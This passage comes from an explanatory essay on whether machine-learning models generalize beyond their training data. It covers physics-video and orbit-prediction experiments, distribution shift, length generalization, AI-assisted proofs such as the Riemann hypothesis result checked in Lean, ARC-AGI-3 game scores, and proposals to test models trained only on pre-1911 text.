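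The models seemed to copy the most similar training video. Models trained only on very slow and very fast balls made a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down to match one group. Models trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball turn around. In another test, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares. When a new video started with a blue ball, the models turned it into a blue square. They kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind.

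The same models could fill small gaps in the range of speeds and combine familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from eight types, which gives 70 combinations, and held back ten for testing. People judged 67 percent of the model's videos of those ten physically implausible when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10 percent when it had trained on 60.

More varied data helped here because it added examples around the test cases. The same is probably true of many tests that researchers call out-of-distribution, including most of the 700 materials tests by Li, Rubungo and colleagues.

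Later work improved predictions outside the training data by adding physics. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) further trained a video model, rewarding motion that obeys Newton's laws. On higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than in training, the ordinary model's error in acceleration nearly doubled, while the rewarded model degraded less. *Least-Action-Guided Diffusion for Physical Extrapolation* (Yang and Bin, 2026) corrects a model's output at the time of prediction using the principle of least action, from which physicists can derive equations of motion. Its predictions for later times, new parameter values and new shapes were better than those of methods that used physics only during training.

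*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) tested eight general video models on 40 tasks with measurable physical criteria, and the best scored only 58 out of 100. That score combines familiar and unfamiliar situations, so it measures how well the models have learned physics more than how far they extrapolate.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also make excellent predictions without learning the underlying law. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions of a planet's next position explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation.

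They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. Three of them didn't involve distance. When they used a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

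Part of this task may have been impossible. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same orbit whatever the planet's mass, so the orbits contain little information about the total force. But they do show how the force changes with distance, and the model's formulas were wrong about that too.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model could predict without learning the law. Models trained to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training rewarded the models for predicting the next move, which didn't require telling those boards apart.

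*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random. The model therefore had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it learned this poorly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or forces.

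Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training, so that the model would tolerate its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they let the model see only the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

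A model can fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit and continue it. When models were given only two positions, they had to calculate the acceleration, and they developed an internal representation of the force.

A transformer can learn something like Newton's law of gravity from orbits. The changes that made this possible were general, but Liu and colleagues chose them knowing that positions are continuous and that a planet's future motion depends on its current state, not its earlier path. Someone studying an unknown system might not know whether the recent past is enough to predict what comes next.

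### Accuracy on a line

Some failures are regular enough to look like a law. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images but kept almost the same ranking. Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found similar relationships for hundreds of models and many kinds of shift in the data. When plotted against each other after a standard rescaling, the models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data lay close to a straight line.

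This relationship can be used to predict a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, but each shift has its own line, and finding that line requires labelled examples from the new conditions. The relationship also does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found only weak relationships for some kinds of image noise and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. Aaronson and colleagues' census models are another exception, because their results in California gave almost no sign of the drop in Texas.

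Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on three of the Camelyon17 hospitals to recognise tumours. It scored a random tumour image above a random normal one 99.8 percent of the time for the training hospitals, but 75 percent of the time on average for a hospital it had not seen. Results for the unseen hospital varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The hospitals stain their samples differently, and converting every image to the same stain colours raised the 75 percent figure to 98 percent. The network had evidently relied on colours that meant something else in the new hospital, and this could not be detected from its accuracy in the training hospitals.

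A task with repeating inputs was an even clearer exception. A transformation that got the frequency wrong by 10 percent had half the error of the correct one on familiar data, but about 30 times its error on new data.

### Longer inputs

Language models face a similar problem with length. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits may later have to add 100-digit numbers. According to *Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025), such tasks each have a step that can repeat any number of times, such as carrying a digit, but training examples contain only a limited number of repetitions. Children who have learned to count to four usually then notice the general rule, but Chang and Bisk report that deep learning models do not generalize in this way.

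Part of the difficulty is how a transformer represents position. It receives a numerical code for each position in a sequence, and the codes for positions beyond its training length did not appear in training. Aguilar and colleagues tested this with a random list of labels that repeated every 64, 256 or 512 positions. The models saw four repetitions and had to continue for two more. With two common kinds of position code, they made no errors within the training length but were wrong at least 96 percent of the time beyond it, almost as bad as guessing. With a code that repeated at the right interval, they were wrong at most about 0.2 percent of the time. The results were nearly the same for Mamba and S4D, which process sequences differently from transformers.

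Again, the code that worked contained the answer, which was the interval at which the list repeats. Models that had to learn the interval during training didn't reliably find it, even though it appeared four times in the data.

In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits, giving each digit a code for its place within its number so that the model could easily line up the units, tens and hundreds. It then added 100-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that, under an idealised way of training, transformers can learn a large family of tasks from short examples and carry them over to longer ones. Their theory also predicted fairly well which tasks real transformers would extend to longer inputs. The theory is closer to a law than accuracy on a line because it separates possible from impossible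 tasks in advance, but it applies to only one type of network and one type of novelty, longer inputs.

### The learner or the problem?

A failure is the learner's fault if another method can succeed with the same data and no equally good explanation of those data would make that method wrong. By this standard, the learner was at fault in the failures caused by the random bins for planets' positions and by the position codes that broke down beyond the training length. It was probably also at fault for the balls that changed speed, because the simple rule "keep moving at the same speed" would have fitted every video of a single ball.

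Sometimes a model that extrapolates one function better has only made a different guess about how the data continue. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on a large collection of time series, continued the sine wave past π with an error of 9 percent, compared with the network's 156 percent, without being given sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the Taylor polynomial instead, it again predicted a sine wave, and its error was almost 100 percent. A method that looks for simple polynomials continued the polynomial perfectly but was wildly wrong about the sine.

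A good enough learner could get both the sine and the polynomial right from exact data, but none could do so reliably from a thousand noisy measurements. The choice between them then has to depend on something other than the measurements. Training on many other series biased TimesFM toward repeating patterns, which is often right because tides, seasons and heartbeats repeat. Larger models trained on more varied data may have better biases, but the measurements still don't show whether a bias is right in a given case.

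A few measurements from just outside the training range can show which way of transforming a model's input is right. In 300 trials with data from a sine wave, Aguilar and colleagues chose between four transformations. Cross-validation, the usual method of testing on held-back training data, picked the right one 81 percent of the time and a polynomial the rest of the time. Testing on a narrow strip just beyond the training range picked the right one every time.

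## Do AI discoveries go beyond the training data?

If a network is trained on a sine wave between −π and π, any input outside that interval is outside its training data. A language model is trained on much of what people have written, and nobody can draw a similar boundary around that text, so people disagree about whether the model's best results lie inside or outside it.

Jeremy Howard helped to develop language models in 2018 and uses one to type about 90 percent of his new code. In a podcast interview in March 2026, he argued that these models are good at combining what they have seen but can't move outside it. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which Anthropic's model Claude had written without access to any compiler's source code. Howard called this a change of style, because the training data contained many copies of a well-known compiler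 by Chris Lattner. Claude's version repeated a design choice that Lattner now regrets and that, according to Howard, no other compiler shares. Howard knew less about mathematics, but mathematicians had told him that AI was solving problems in their field by combining closely related results.

The compiler is good evidence of copying, but the general claim is hard to test. Someone who knows a thousand techniques can choose five of them in about eight trillion ways, and most human discoveries also combine older ideas. If we count every success as recombination and every failure as a step outside the data, we are setting the boundary after seeing the results, as the chemists did when they judged extrapolation. A useful version of the claim must predict what models won't find. Howard's remark about closely related results came close to such a prediction, and developments over the next eight months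 tested it.

### An unlikely counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the number of pairs stays below *n*^1.01, or any other fixed power above 1, once *n* is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

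The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. There are many larger number systems of this kind, each with a degree that measures its size. The model built its sets of points from an endless series of these systems with ever higher degree. Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). Their version guarantees about *n* to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ pairs. That number reaches 2*n* only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have confirmed the guarantee by drawing points and counting.

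Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. A theorem from the 1960s supplies the series of number systems, and others had used such series to pack spheres and design codes. The new step was to let the degree of the number systems grow in a problem about a flat plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed this because the obvious construction gives the same result as Erdős's grid in any single number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it so often fails.

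The nine don't fully agree on how original the proof is. Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Both could be right, because nobody had a reason to assemble the experts. Bloom notes that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist in generalising the grid and know the relevant number theory.

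Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how far a proof lies from what experts already know by the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If that hint is *k* bits long, an expert without it could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so Gowers proposes a difficulty of roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time needed once the hint is known. On this measure, if a system can try a thousand times as many ideas as a person, it needs about ten fewer bits of hint. Gowers guesses that a few short hints would have been enough here, such as "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction".

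Nobody can calculate this length exactly, since it is Kolmogorov complexity with an expert in place of the computer. Still, the recombination argument is better stated in terms of this length than in terms of whether a proof is inside or outside the data, because length makes distance from the data a matter of degree.

### From one line to 17 million

The next famous result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, short enough to check by hand. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose that a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Then two points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that no two points do, however far apart. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026, and Ramos, Hulak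 and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao explains how unlikely the counterexample looks. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients vanish, but a polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map.

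Mathematicians later found a simpler explanation, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which of the three brackets is the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output. The next step is to reduce this multiplication to three dimensions while keeping that property. Any mathematician would recognize the parts, but nobody had put them together.

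Wood warns that looking only at famous successes leaves out all the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, notes that AI systems had produced their best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If the systems solve only the easiest ones, their successes are little evidence of how well they could do on a problem someone else chose.

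The Riemann hypothesis was such a problem. It says that all the important zeros of a particular function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. On November 20 Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines for Lean, a program that checks every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A version of about 76,000 lines passed the same week.

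In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this case differs from earlier results because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. After the earlier results, people could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

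That is a good answer to the worry about selection, although Claude did not work alone. Alpöge chose the starting point, an analogy with a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. He says Claude then went far beyond what he knew. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage can't say how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in steering AI and how much from better models and more computing power (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). In Gowers's terms, Alpöge gave Claude some hints, but nobody has measured how many bits of information they contained.

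These cases contradict Howard's narrower claim that AI only joins closely related results. The broader claim that everything in them is recombination may be true, but recombination would then include some of the hardest things mathematicians have ever tried to do.

### Why proofs are a special case

When a model adds two 20-digit numbers, that pair almost certainly never appeared in its training data, because there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs. The answer is new, but the rules of addition already determine it. Similarly, a provable statement has no Shannon uncertainty once the axioms are given, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit finding its proof, just as it doesn't limit learning chess from the rules.

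The search can still be enormous. If each of the 76,000 lines in the shorter Riemann proof were a choice between only two options, there would be more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Lean rejects an invalid step at once, but it doesn't show whether a valid step helps to complete the proof. Claude therefore had to make good guesses about which ideas from other proofs would work on a problem that nobody had solved. This is real out-of-distribution generalization, though with the unusual advantage that a wrong guess wasted only computing time.

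A wrong guess about an unseen physical regime is harder to catch. Suppose two theories agree about warm water but disagree about whether it freezes. Lean would accept a correct derivation from either one, so it cannot show which theory is right. The same limit applies to much better theories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases. Such a proof can establish what follows from the equations. But the equations treat a fluid as continuous, and no proof about them can show whether a real fluid still obeys them in a channel a few molecules wide.

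Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, nearly agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he expects such systems to do best where answers can be verified. Testing a prediction about an unobserved regime requires an experiment, which produces new data.

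Better search could still improve physical predictions a great deal, because existing theories and measurements have consequences that nobody has worked out. For example, the energy limit of Fermi's theory was implicit in measurements of neutron decay. But no amount of calculation from those measurements would have revealed the weak collisions observed in 1973.

### Games without instructions

Mathematics has fixed rules that models read about in training, but ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, uses unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 percent.

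| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the November ones from Faisal. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

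OpenAI was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on simple games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Its score tripled when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compressed its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but with these changes GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. It had failed earlier because it kept losing its reasoning, though an observer could easily have concluded that the game lay outside its training distribution.

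The player can experiment, so the high scores don't show prediction without data either. If a button might do any of eight things, one press can supply the missing three bits, just as the player learns more from one flip of coin B than from any number of flips of coin A. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, which is evidence of very efficient learning from new observations. The games also rely only on basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, so their rules probably belong to a family that the model is already biased towards.

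It is harder to say how much practice on similar puzzles contributed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using a smaller, openly available model. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games. The system tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. That suggests exploration can account for much of the score. However, one version switched after six hours to weights trained with rewards (reinforcement learning), so practice may have helped too.

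A cleaner test would be to show a model the opening screen of each game and ask it to predict what every button does before it presses any. Success would have to come from what the model knew before the game.

Marcus thinks the key question about GPT-6 Astra is how robustly it can model new environments, and a high score on one set of games can't answer that. Success on harder problems is also weak evidence of robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it scored badly on games that people can solve. People's ideas of what is far from the training data are poor predictors of a model's errors.

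### A model from 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in *"It's Soon"* (2026).

This is a much fairer task than inferring the theory from a falling apple, because by 1911 astronomers knew about the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, physicists had special relativity, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The test also has a numerical answer that the model couldn't copy, because Einstein calculated in 1911 that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half of what the finished theory gives.

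A success would show that a machine can find a deep physical theory when the evidence for it already exists, but not that it can do so without the evidence. A better test of that might be to ask a model what happens to the electrical resistance of mercury near absolute zero. Lord Kelvin had expected the resistance of metals to rise there, while others expected it to fall smoothly. In April 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory found that mercury's resistance vanishes suddenly at about 4 kelvin. No earlier measurements had shown such a jump. A model trained only on text from before that month could hardly have had good grounds for predicting it, so a model that did predict it reliably would seriously weaken the case for a strict limit.

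Researchers have already built models with early cut-off dates. Ranke-4B, from a group at the University of Zurich and elsewhere, is a family of language models trained on historical text, with the earliest cut-off in 1913. It is meant to help historians study how people of the time wrote and thought. With about four billion parameters, it is far smaller than the models that prove theorems, so if it failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence about what a larger model could do. The surviving text from before 1911 is also a small training set by current standards. Adding text written by a modern model would make it large enough but might bring in modern physics.

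Later knowledge can also enter the training data in other ways. A scan of a book from 1905 may include a preface from 1960, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a book. Training the model to answer questions usually requires examples written by people who know later physics or by models trained on it.

Less obviously, the prompt can give away part of the answer. Asking for a new theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit rules out a hidden planet, which Le Verrier wrongly thought was the cause. Gowers makes a similar point about the unit distance problem. "Look for a counterexample" is formally a one-bit hint, but it gives more information when experts think a counterexample is unlikely. If they gave it a 5 percent chance, the hint provides 4.3 bits. Choosing Mercury from a thousand puzzles of the time would add another ten bits, and so would picking the best of a thousand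 answers. To limit these effects, researchers could fix their prompts and scoring in advance, include puzzles that turned out to have ordinary solutions, and count every wrong theory the model proposes.

Testing models on unsolved problems avoids most of these difficulties. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody had found it yet. The equivalent test in physics would be to publish a model's numerical predictions about a regime that nobody has measured, have experimenters measure it, and repeat this many times.
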